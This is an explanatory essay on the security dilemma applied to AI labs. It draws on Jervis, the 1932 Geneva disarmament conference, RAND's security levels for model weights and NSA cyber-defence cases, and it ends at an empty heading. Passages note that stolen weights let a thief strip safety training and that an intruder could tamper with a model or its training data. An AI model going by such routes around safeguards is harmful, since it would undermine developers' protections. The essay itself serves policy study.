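# Telling protective AI lab security measures apart from intelligence-gathering operations

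## What is the security dilemma, and why does it arise over AI labs?

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, even if it means no harm. Historians and political scientists have used the concept to argue about the causes of the First World War and the Cold War. A version of it now arises over AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. Foreign states have good reason to steal from these labs. The labs and the governments that help them take many steps to prevent theft, and some of those steps look much like spying to other states.

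The idea of the security dilemma goes back at least to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Its modern form dates from 1950, when the political scientist John Herz used the phrase in the title of an article. The historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament in a book the following year. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2001) traces the dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could hold them to their agreements. A government may be sure that its neighbour means well today, but it cannot be sure that this will still be true in ten years, and it cannot prove its own future good behaviour either, so it arms. Weapons that would help it fight off an invasion would usually also let it threaten others, so the neighbour buys weapons and looks for allies too. Both sides then have more reason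 for fear than they had at the start, even though neither wanted a conflict.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and the United States demanded their removal, shows how the security dilemma works and how hard it is to be certain that it is at work. At first glance, Jervis writes, both governments acted from fear. Washington had misjudged the pace of the Soviet missile programme, and Moscow had exaggerated the danger to Cuba and to itself. Each wanted to hold the other in check, and the crisis ended once each understood this. Later research indicated that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the missiles partly to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which is an offensive aim. But on Jervis's reading, Khrushchev cared so much about Berlin for defensive reasons: he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German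 hands and prop up the East German regime. Whether the missiles seem defensive or offensive therefore depends on how far back one traces the motives for placing them.

Jervis concludes that a state's conduct alone seldom shows whether it is driven by fear of loss or hope of gain, since both can lead to the same hostile act. Governments in the middle of a crisis also lack the archives that historians can consult. The concept of a security dilemma applies only when both sides are security-seeking states, meaning that they want to keep what they have and do not aim to expand at others' expense. Nazi Germany, by contrast, was willing to risk its own survival for a chance to remake the world, and conciliating such a state endangers the conciliator. Jervis also allows for a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but a shift in power or technology makes it unattainable.

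### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, called the weights the crown jewels of an AI organisation. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. RAND estimates that a thief who had the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write. Besides the weights, the thief would need only computers and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fill, and RAND thinks it might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

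A state may want to steal an AI model's weights partly for the same reason it would steal any industrial secret, which is to close a technological gap without spending the money and time on research. Stolen weights are more useful than a stolen blueprint because they work immediately. *After Mythos*, a policy memo on AI and national security by Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino, puts China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and a successful theft could erase a lead of that size overnight. Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that a thief can also remove the safety training a developer added before release.

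A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Or it can try to obtain the techniques that make models better for a given amount of computing. An employee can reveal such a technique in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that these techniques halved the computing that language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

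On 21 July 2026 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives held an open hearing on the threats facing the country 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It was part of a yearlong review of whether the intelligence agencies are ready for the next 25 years, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that several witnesses discussed the AI labs. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, thought that American counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, had fallen well behind because the campaign against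 terrorism after 2001 diverted resources from tracking China. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the range of targets had widened and now especially included private companies.

The remarks Defense One reported were expert judgement, and none described a foreign service stealing the weights of a leading model. The public evidence concerns related offences. In later testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith cited Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material while secretly building a business in China. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. Feith also cited an April 2026 White House statement that foreign entities, principally in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of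 proxy accounts. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, arguably two, whose weights had leaked irretrievably, which shows at least that weights can get out. A successful theft by a capable intelligence service might leave no public trace, so the lack of a known case offers little reassurance.

### How well the labs are guarded

The 2024 RAND report also supplied the scale that specialists now use to compare labs, which has five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A lab at SL1 can stop amateurs. SL3 should hold against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 against most standard operations by the leading state hacking services, and SL5 against most top-priority operations by the very best of those services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force of industry and government specialists, gives an idea of what a top-priority operation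 involves. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the job with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Labs do not announce their security level, so it has to be estimated. The most recent estimate, in the spring 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures, such as Anthropic's practice of letting machines run only approved programs. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart thought that most labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some were much lower. Rosen and Covino consider most of the companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as to states, which would mean that they do not fully meet even SL3. An incident in April 2026 gives this view some support. An unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model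 that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. The estimates differ by about one level, but all of them put the labs below the level needed to keep out a determined state.

That shortfall is a reason for governments to get involved. Feith argues that no private company can match the capabilities of a hostile state, and wants Washington to give the labs classified warnings, help with vetting staff and support in investigations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at the top two levels might be impossible without government help. Rosen and Covino propose a voluntary arrangement in which the National Security Agency (NSA) helps developers detect threats. The NSA defends American networks, but it also spies on foreign ones. The next recommendation in their memo is that American intelligence set up a dedicated capability to track rivals' computing infrastructure,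 models and technical talent. Both proposals are reasonable, but because they appear one after the other in the same list, an official in Beijing could see the NSA's help for developers as part of the intelligence effort.

### Taking information and doing damage

Intelligence-gathering means taking information, such as by reading messages, copying files or finding out who works on what. The owner's systems keep working, and if the operation goes well, the owner never learns of it. An attack damages or disrupts systems, as when the malicious software Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, or when an operation blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015. States tolerate a lot of spying from one another but much less sabotage, so it matters to a government which one it has found.

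In a computer network it often cannot tell. Spying and sabotage both begin with an intrusion, which is entry without the owner's permission, whatever the purpose. Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a work that predates his years in the White House, explains why the overlap is so large. A state can build a missile at home and aim it later. Software that is to do precise damage usually needs tailoring to its target, so the attacker must get in long beforehand, look around, and perhaps test the code on a replica. An owner who discovers the intruder at that stage sees somebody reading and mapping, which is also what a spy does. And a spy can turn into a saboteur without breaking in a second time. Attackers have wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, at Sony and at the casino firm Las Vegas Sands, and Buchanan observes that none of these attacks required more access than an intrusion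 with purely defensive aims would. (States do enter each other's networks partly for defence, to learn what attacks are coming, and the alarm this causes is what Buchanan means by the cybersecurity dilemma.)

The overlap is only partial. Engineers can separate permission to read a file from permission to alter it, and somebody with one employee's stolen password may be able to copy a few documents and do nothing else. An intruder with administrator access to an AI lab's systems has no such limits and could copy the weights or tamper with the model or its training data. Thiergart ranks tampering alongside theft as a danger. She expects the temptation to tamper to grow as labs hand over more of their research to AI systems, because a setback of weeks, or even days, might then decide who leads for good.

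### A lock or a spy

When an American lab protects itself, with some help from its government, a foreign state, most obviously China, sees only part of what the lab does, such as a guarded building, a team that studies foreign hackers, or an agreement with an intelligence agency. It may also find an unexplained intruder in one of its own networks. It can't see the purpose behind any of this, so it must judge whether it is looking at protection or espionage. If it mistakes protection for espionage, it will respond to a threat that does not exist, and its response will alarm the Americans. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses secrets or learns too late that an adversary was already inside its systems. Jervis held that states can ease the dilemma by adopting an unmistakably defensive posture. It is unclear how far an AI lab can do that, since some of the most useful defensive measures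 involve watching the attacker. It is also unclear whether a rival who could tell the difference would feel any safer.

The theory fits AI labs badly in one respect, because Jervis wrote about states and the leading American labs are private companies. Companies can rely on courts and police to enforce their agreements, while states have no higher authority to do so. Companies also face tighter legal limits. American law forbids a firm to break into the computers of whoever stole from it, as Buchanan notes, but the government may break in, even before any theft. Considered on its own, then, a law-abiding lab's security work should be fairly easy to recognize as protective.

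But the labs do not act alone. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to another House committee, Chris Meserole (2026) described voluntary channels through which many developers already pass information to the US government. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also share threat information with one another. Feith calls what the labs hold "strategic national assets". A foreign government that hears this has little reason to think a lab will keep what it learns about that government's hackers to itself. A lab also has limited means of reassuring that government, because it can show visitors around its own buildings and make promises about its own staff but cannot promise anything on behalf of the NSA.

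## Can defensive measures be told apart from offensive ones?

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis therefore asked under what conditions a state can make itself safer without threatening others. He thought this depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether others can tell the two apart.

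### Two variables and four worlds

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. If a state has to spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, both will tend to buy attacking forces and race each other. If defence is cheaper, each side can respond with a smaller increase than the one before, and the race gradually ends. When striking first brings a large gain, a crisis can also turn into a war that neither side wanted, because both are afraid to wait.

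Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, and they are often wrong. Prussia won Bismarck's wars between 1864 and 1871 quickly and with limited losses, which convinced European governments that attacking would succeed again. In 1914 both sides rushed to attack first, but trenches and machine guns then held the armies in place for years.

The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an outside observer can tell purely protective measures from those that also enable attack. It is separate from whether attack or defence has the advantage. Defence may be much stronger even when the same guns serve both purposes, and attack may be stronger even when it requires clearly offensive equipment. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

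| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma persists, but states may still find policies that leave both safe |
| **Observers can tell offence from defence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors and get warning | Doubly stable |

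Europe before 1914 comes nearest to the worst case, in which attack has the advantage, or leaders think it does, and offensive measures look just like defensive ones. Jervis thinks most of history has been milder. Forts and natural obstacles usually favour the defender, but the armies and mobile guns that supplement them can also support an attack. A government in such a world learns little about its rival's intentions from the kinds of weapons the rival buys. It can still look at how many the rival buys, but a frightened state may arm as heavily as a greedy one.

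Jervis had to invent an example of a world in which attack has the advantage but is easy to recognise. Two nuclear powers keep their missiles on submarines, and both become very good at hunting submarines. Either could show that it wanted only safety by not hunting the other's submarines. But each would also want some protection that didn't depend on the other's fear of retaliation. And because each knew it had no plans to attack, it would probably assume that its submarine-hunting worried nobody.

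The safest world is one where defence is strong and defensive forces can be told apart from offensive ones. Peaceful states then have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. Jervis believes that Europe would have been in this position in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned. This seems to conflict with his remark in the same article that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe during most of the period between 1871 and 1914. Perhaps he means that the difference appeared only towards the end of that period, but he does not explain.

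Jervis gives more weight to distinguishability than to whether defence has the advantage. An advantage for the defence can only soften the dilemma, because when one state adds to its strength, its neighbour still loses some safety, even if less than the first state gains. If the weapons that protect cannot attack, the neighbour loses no safety, and the premise of the dilemma fails. Jervis therefore writes that differentiation, his word for distinguishability, "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma. It only comes close because attack may still be so effective that even a security-seeking state gives up on pure defence, and because a later government may abandon a peaceful posture.

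### What distinguishability is worth

Jervis expects three benefits when defence is at least as strong as attack and others can recognise it as defence. First, security-seeking states can identify one another, which gives them a basis for cooperation. Second, they get warning of aggression, because an aggressor must first build and deploy offensive weapons, which takes time and is hard to hide. They can keep their own forces small until they see this happening. Third, they have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on weapons useful for attack. Franklin Roosevelt told the disarmament conference at Geneva in 1933 that if all nations gave up such weapons, defences would automatically become impregnable.

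States have rarely signed treaties banning offensive weapons. Jervis concludes that either states do not always want others to be safe, or offensive weapons are hard to tell apart from defensive ones.

The warning also helps only if states interpret it correctly. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked why it wanted more arms. His suspicion was justified. A Japanese spokesman had reasoned in the same way about the United States in 1930. Japan wanted a heavy cruiser force 70 percent as large as the American one, but the United States would accept only 60. He took this as a sign that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking. Jervis observes that states tend to underestimate how threatening they look, so such inferences often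 go wrong. Such a mistake deepens the security dilemma, because the state now believes it has proof that the other is hostile.

Even when everyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones, a security-seeking state will want offensive arms under any of three conditions. Attack may have such an advantage that a purely defensive force costs too much. The state may need to retake territory it lost at the start of a war. Or it may have to attack the enemy's territory, either because the enemy will not make peace until it loses land or because the state has promised to help a third country. After the First World War, France could protect its allies in Eastern Europe only by attacking Germany, and a French army able to do that endangered Germany whatever France intended.

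Aggressors also buy defensive equipment. A bulletproof vest is as useful to a robber as to a policeman, and a state that plans to attack across one frontier will want forts on another. So neither offensive nor defensive weapons are enough to establish their owner's motive. But an owner whose force consists almost wholly of defensive weapons cannot attack anyone at present.

### Immobility, surprise and predominant use

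Jervis sees the essence of defence as keeping the other side out of one's territory. A purely defensive weapon can do this without being able to enter the enemy's territory, and its clearest sign is immobility. Forts, fixed guns and early-warning systems cannot enter enemy territory. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which made supply harder for an invader, but also for Russia if it invaded. Some armies are also immobile in effect. A citizen militia with short terms of service and slow mobilisation may fight well at home but badly, or not at all, abroad.

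The test fails if a weapon is even slightly mobile. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, although anti-aircraft missiles sound purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them.

Weapons and strategies that work only against an unprepared victim, by contrast, are almost always offensive. Jervis finds the same principle behind the widespread laws against concealed weapons. A Philadelphia newspaper of the mid-nineteenth century called knives, dirks and sword canes "entirely useless" for defence. That view has some merit, since a weapon cannot deter an attacker who doesn't see it.

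Neither test gives a clear result for most weapons, so Jervis asks whether a weapon is more useful in attack or in defence. One way to find out is to imagine that the other side does not have it. By this test, tanks were mainly an offensive weapon between Germany and France in 1940. German tanks broke through the French lines, and Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because nothing else gave it a chance of breaking through. French tanks, properly concentrated, could have stopped the German ones, but France would not have needed them if Germany had none. The answer might be different on another frontier or between other armies, which makes the test hard to write into a treaty.

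### The Geneva conference of 1932

Governments tried to write such a treaty in 1932, and their attempt remains the main practical test of the distinction. About 55 nations took part in the Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments, which opened in Geneva that February. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1932), the record of debates in the House of Commons, reports that the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, discussed the idea there on 13 May. He said that if a treaty limited the number of weapons of each type, each state would name its own maximum, and would probably choose a high one to be safe. He wanted to add "qualitative disarmament", an agreement to give up certain kinds of weapons altogether, which would apply the same rule to every state. He admitted that it was not easy to draw an exact line between offensive and defensive weapons.

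Others thought the distinction impossible to draw. The Spanish delegate, Salvador de Madariaga, said that whether a weapon serves attack or defence depends on "which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister thought that only an inquiry into a country's intentions could answer the question. According to Jervis, Simon replied that a blurred line did not rule out clear cases on both sides that every practical person could recognise.

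The conference had sided with Simon on 22 April. It approved the principle of qualitative disarmament and instructed expert commissions to pick out the weapons that were "most specifically offensive", "most efficacious against national defence" or "most threatening to civilians".

The League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932) presents the findings of a special committee of fourteen states on chemical weapons. The members agreed unanimously that gas threatened civilians, because nobody controls where it goes after its release. They did not agree that it was specifically offensive, since some thought it just as effective in defence. They also saw that a chemical becomes a weapon only through use, and that the same substance and some of the equipment for spreading it may have peaceful purposes. The committee therefore proposed to outlaw the use of harmful substances against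 an enemy, along with any device built specially for that purpose. The Soviet delegation objected that it was more important to forbid peacetime preparations for chemical warfare. This is a serious objection for the security dilemma, because states have to judge one another before anyone has used a weapon.

The League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932) show that the land commission agreed unanimously on 23 May that any gun can serve attack or defence, that guns become more offensive as their power and range increase, and that the most threatening mobile guns are those able to destroy permanent forts. It put the calibre needed at above 320 millimetres for the strongest forts and about 250 or more for medium ones. Delegations disagreed about smaller guns, variously placing the start of the threat at about 100, 155 or 220 millimetres, and some delegates thought guns in this middle range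 were more necessary to national defence than threatening to it.

The delegations did not agree on a common text about tanks. Many counted every tank as offensive, while others counted only those above 20 to 25 tons. France counted only those above 70 tons, arguing that nothing lighter could assault a modern fort. The experts added that a country with the right industry and materials could begin turning ordinary vehicles into makeshift tanks within three weeks.

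Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, attributed some of this disagreement over tanks to the technical experts' political worries in *500.A15A4 Land Armaments/91*, a telegram to Washington. The defeated powers of the First World War wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties denied them, France wanted no limits on mechanised warfare, and Britain feared for its lighter vehicles. Gibson also noted that the French argument contradicted what the Americans knew of French thinking, in which medium tanks might be offensive but the heaviest, with their short range, could only be defensive. The British figure also changed, from 25 tons in May 1932 to 20 tons by July, according to Hansard (1932). In March 1933 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed a draft treaty with a limit of 16 tons, according to *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies,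 2004).

Time's *The Bear's Plan* recounts Madariaga's fable about this kind of problem. At the animals' disarmament conference, the lion looks at the eagle and proposes abolishing talons, the tiger looks at the elephant and proposes abolishing tusks, and so on, until the bear proposes abolishing everything except the universal embrace.

The naval commission found that nearly all naval weapons are both offensive and defensive, and that a weapon's character "even varies according to the circumstances of the different countries". It settled on the narrower question of which weapons would most help an attacker succeed quickly, but its members could not agree on an answer. The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia called battleships the backbone of defence for countries with long sea routes, while seventeen other delegations called them offensive above a certain size. France, Poland and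 several others considered the submarine the best defence of a small or medium navy. The Americans considered it offensive because it suits secret preparation and sudden attack, a criterion close to Jervis's test of surprise. China and Italy thought that countries needed submarines for defence while other fleets had battleships, but that submarines would become offensive if there were no battleships. Time reported that when the French delegate called Germany's new "pocket battleship" definitely offensive, his German colleague brought up the wartime blockade of German ports, and within a few sentences the two were discussing Napoleon.

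Self-interest explains much of this, but the fable is too simple. The Americans had submarines of their own, and Japan called aircraft carriers offensive even though it had them. Delegations seem to have considered what they most feared from others, which depended on geography and neighbours as much as on their own fleets.

The air commission agreed that all military aircraft can be used to attack to some extent, particularly in a sudden strike in peacetime, and that the danger grows with how much an aircraft can carry and its ability to reach its target. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reports that the commission had already rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force, so it had none to lose.

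Delegations disagreed even about whether forts were defensive. Belgium argued, much as Jervis would later, that a state with aggressive plans spends its money on a field army, since a fortress is almost useless in an invasion. Germany replied in effect that a fortress close to the frontier shelters troops who can cross quickly and guns that can fire into the neighbour's territory. The British delegation pointed out that this objection was really to the troops and guns, which seems right. The Spanish delegation's remark that forts may help an attacker indirectly, by freeing soldiers for use elsewhere, is harder to dismiss.

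In June, a correspondent at Geneva complained that several dozen men on the expert commissions had brought the conference to its lowest level, in a dispatch preserved in the newspaper archive Papers Past. The conference went on for another two years without producing a treaty. Germany, by then under Hitler, walked out for good in October 1933, and the conference adjourned for the last time in June 1934. Historians still argue about which government was to blame, but in Davies's account the main quarrel was between Germany's claim to equal rights and France's demand for security guarantees, and the definition of a tank was minor by comparison.

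So Geneva is weaker evidence against the distinction than it looks. On land, where the experts got furthest, they agreed about the guns that could destroy a fortress and disagreed about the middle of the range, roughly as Simon had predicted. Madariaga's remark is true of a rifle or a medium gun but mostly false of a concrete wall. The delegates were also negotiating rules that would bind their own countries, so they had reason to dispute every ton and millimetre. A government that only wants to know what its neighbour is doing can accept a less precise answer.

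### Can anyone measure it?

The political scientists who took up the argument after Jervis wrote mostly about the other variable, the balance between attack and defence. Jack Levy (1984), in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, complained that scholars had defined the balance in incompatible ways, including the ease of conquest, the cost of overcoming a defence, and the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that makes sense under one definition may not make sense under another. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theory.

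In *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics*, Sean Lynn-Jones (1995) defended the theory while granting that most weapons can serve both purposes. He argued that the theory doesn't need to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, because a new technology can make attack easier or harder overall even if every weapon is useful to both attackers and defenders. His argument supports the idea of an offense-defense balance, but it doesn't show that offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, which is what matters to a government trying to judge its neighbour's intentions.

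In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser argued that analysts should ask whether a state could choose forces that meet its defensive needs while adding less to its ability to attack, rather than whether a weapon is offensive by itself. An analyst can try to answer that question for two particular states with a particular border. In 1998, Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They assumed that both sides use their forces about as well as possible, and they thought analysts could estimate the ratio as military planners do, by working out how a campaign would go.

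The dispute continued. A Belfer Center reader on the subject includes Glaser and Kaufmann's article, an exchange with three critics titled *Taking Offense at Offense-Defense Theory*, and later articles by Keir Lieber and Karen Ruth Adams. Lieber found little support for the theory in cases such as railways and tanks, but Adams studied the record since 1800 and found that states attacked more often when offence had the advantage.

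Few people on either side of the debate now claim that a weapon is offensive by nature, but they still disagree about whether anyone can compare whole forces in a given place reliably enough to be useful. Planners make such estimates for land wars, and rough ones are probably good enough to tell a line of forts from an invasion army. But the method works only if the analyst can see the forces and knows what they can do.

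A rival often cannot tell whether an AI lab's security measures are defensive or offensive. A guarded building passes the test of immobility, as a fort does. An intrusion into a foreign network fails both that test and the test of surprise, since it usually succeeds only while the network's owner does not notice. If only spies and attackers used intrusions, a state that found one could conclude that the intruder was spying or attacking. But Jervis allowed that a security-seeking state may want offensive means when pure defence costs too much, and some defenders of computer networks believe they are in that position.

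## Why would a defender break into another state's networks?

A state that only wants to protect its own networks can still gain from breaking into a rival's, as Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He also argues that states wanting the option of a cyberattack have to enter the target's network long before they need the attack. A state that finds an intruder therefore cannot tell whether the intruder is there to attack or to defend itself, so it assumes the worst and often responds with intrusions of its own. As a result, two states that mean each other no harm can end up inside each other's systems.

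### Why attackers come early

Buchanan divides a cyber operation into eight steps. The attackers choose a target, develop their tools, get authorisation, break in, set up a channel for sending commands, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, set off the harmful code and confirm that it worked. Hilary Hurd, who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute (2017), notes that gaining useful access is by far the hardest part. A government that waits for a war before trying to break in may not have access when it needs it.

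*The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) gives the example of Nitro Zeus, an American operation against Iran in the early years of the Obama administration. It targeted the nuclear site at Fordo, and American hackers also got into Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems. They were preparing for a conflict in case talks over Iran's uranium enrichment failed, although their government was trying to avoid one.

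Early access does not last forever. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of Buchanan's book with his reply, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University points out that the longer an intruder waits, the more likely it is to be discovered. The target may also change its systems and shut the intruder out by accident. Slayton thinks Buchanan makes staying inside a network sound too easy. If she is right, attackers have to keep breaking in, and they may feel pressure to strike before they lose access.

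### What a defender learns

Attackers seldom connect to their victims directly. They send commands and collect stolen files through servers elsewhere, and a defender who learns the addresses of those servers can block traffic to and from them. A copy of the attackers' malicious code shows what traces it leaves, so defenders can search their own machines for those traces and may find break-ins that have already happened. If they know how the attackers plan to get in and whom they plan to target, they can strengthen those points beforehand. They may also learn that the attackers hold a zero-day, which is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about. The defenders can then warn the maker, or protect their own systems, before anyone uses it. (Buchanan reserves the term "active defence" for measures on the defender's own network, as Kello notes, so he does not apply it to these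 break-ins.)

All of this depends on detecting threats early. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, said that cyber capabilities are very easy to defend against once you know much about them, which is why governments keep them so secret. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (2018) describes Territorial Dispute, an NSA team that worked to spot and counter sophisticated state hackers when they first appeared. The outlet's intelligence sources said the agency set up the team after hackers believed to be Chinese stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American contractors in 2007. By 2013 the NSA was tracking at least 45 foreign state operations.

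One might object that only the most capable states could defend themselves this way. Buchanan replies that the United States probably needs break-ins less than other countries do, because large telecommunications companies help it watch so much of the traffic passing through the core of the internet. Canada's signals intelligence agency had more than 200 sensors around the world for similar purposes. Other states may have more need to break in, as Buchanan argues, but still lack the skill.

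### BYZANTINE CANDOR

Buchanan's main example began with a long series of Chinese break-ins that the NSA called BYZANTINE HADES. According to a State Department cable quoted in the Washington Times (2011), they dated back to at least 2003, and the victims included American and foreign governments and defence contractors. NSA's *Analysis of Chinese methods and performed actions* (2015) counts at least 30,000 incidents and 500 significant intrusions in Defense Department systems, and puts the cost of assessing the damage and rebuilding networks at more than $100 million.

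BYZANTINE CANDOR was the agency's name for one group within this campaign. According to *NSA Summaries*, Parsons's catalogue of the files Edward Snowden leaked, the group sent its victims emails designed to trick them into running malicious software and stole more than 2,500 files from two defence contractors.

The defenders at the NSA's Threat Operations Center wanted to know more about the Chinese group, so they asked the agency's own hackers, a unit called Tailored Access Operations, for intelligence they could act on. The hackers started with the intermediate machines that the group used, and watched its operators at work from there. Then they traced the operators back to their base and got into five of the computers the group used to launch its operations. The NSA attributed one of the machines it reached to the People's Liberation Army and thought it belonged to the team's leader. According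 to Parsons, the agency learned enough to profile that person.

The NSA took information about the group's future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials and of employees of the government and its contractors. It also took the source code of the group's tools, including some new ones, and learned which software flaws the group was exploiting.

This material was useful because the agency had an automatic system to feed it into. Slides by the NSA (2015) describe the system, TUTELAGE, which combines intelligence gathered abroad with sensors at the edge of the Defense Department's networks. When traffic matches a known threat, the system can raise an alert, block the traffic, slow it down, send back something the attackers do not expect, or let them believe they have succeeded. By 2011 the NSA was using it to block 28 major categories of threat. In one of the successes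 Buchanan reports, the defenders anticipated a BYZANTINE HADES attempt against four senior military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and stopped it before it did any harm.

The case shows that a break-in can serve defence, since having the attackers' source code and target list helps a defender. It is harder to say how much it helps, because the account rests on internal documents in which the NSA described its own success. Buchanan also does not link the five computers to the attempt on the military leaders, or estimate how the defenders would have managed without those computers.

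### From defence to spying

A defender can use the same access for espionage without breaking in again. In an article for its staff, the NSA (2011) describes how defenders examined malicious files aimed at Defense Department users in July 2009 and found the address of a server that controlled another group's operations, code-named BYZANTINE RAPTOR. Tailored Access Operations gained lasting access to the server. Documents that China had stolen from the United Nations passed through it, and the NSA's UN specialists used them to write three intelligence reports. The article presents this as a triumph of cooperation between the agency's defensive and offensive sides.

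The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* describes an NSA team that noticed somebody taking about ten sensitive Indian diplomatic documents a day. By collecting the same documents, the NSA got around the encryption that had kept it from reading them, and it also learned about Chinese methods.

A defender who finds an unpublished software flaw faces the sharpest choice, because after reporting it to the maker they can no longer count on using it. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* quotes an NSA employee who recalled finding that another actor was breaking into a shared target with such a flaw, or zero-day. The NSA captured the flaw and used it too, which the employee called a "big win".

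Network defence and intelligence gathering even share some techniques. One is to intercept what two computers send each other and read or alter it. Slides by the NSA (2015) on foreign intelligence in support of defence illustrate this technique twice, once as exploitation and once as network defence.

Buchanan argues that an outsider cannot see an intruder's purpose. The problem in these cases is worse than his argument requires. In the BYZANTINE RAPTOR case, the NSA came to have two purposes at once, so even an outsider who knew everything could not have called the intrusion purely defensive.

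### Why the owner is alarmed

Buchanan compares a defensive intrusion to a defensive invasion. Stationing troops on a rival's territory could make a state safer, because they would see preparations for an attack and could stop it before it started. But this would be an invasion whatever the state said about its motives, and it would very likely lead to fighting. A network intrusion collects information in secret without taking territory, and governments have long tolerated spying because they all do it.

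Network owners have less reason to tolerate a spy who can also do damage. Kello contrasts intrusion with a spy satellite, which can watch an enemy's troops from a distance. To learn about a rival's cyber capabilities, a state has to get deep into the rival's networks, and whatever it learns there would also help an attacker. Each side usually knows that the other has such capabilities, but not how powerful they are or what they are aimed at. Hurd adds that even if the owner guesses the intruder's intentions correctly, those intentions can change overnight.

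A government's public reaction to an intruder is only partial evidence of what it fears. In September 2022 China accused the NSA's Tailored Access Operations of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, and The Stack reported that the accusation covered tens of thousands of attacks on Chinese networks. The university runs a government-backed aeronautics programme, which makes it an obvious target for ordinary spying. But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to choose alarming words, called the tool found in the university's email system a weapon and the operation a cyberattack in Cao's *'Concealed, adaptable' weapon of NSA's cyberattack on leading Chinese aviation university exposed* (2022).

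However, American officials have used similar language about spying. In his reply to the reviewers, Buchanan recalls Moonlight Maze, a large Russian espionage campaign against unclassified American networks in the late 1990s. The deputy secretary of defense told Congress that it meant the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In 1998, when three teenagers and a twenty-year-old broke into American military systems for fun, in a case called Solar Sunrise, senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack.

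### Hackers who are not states

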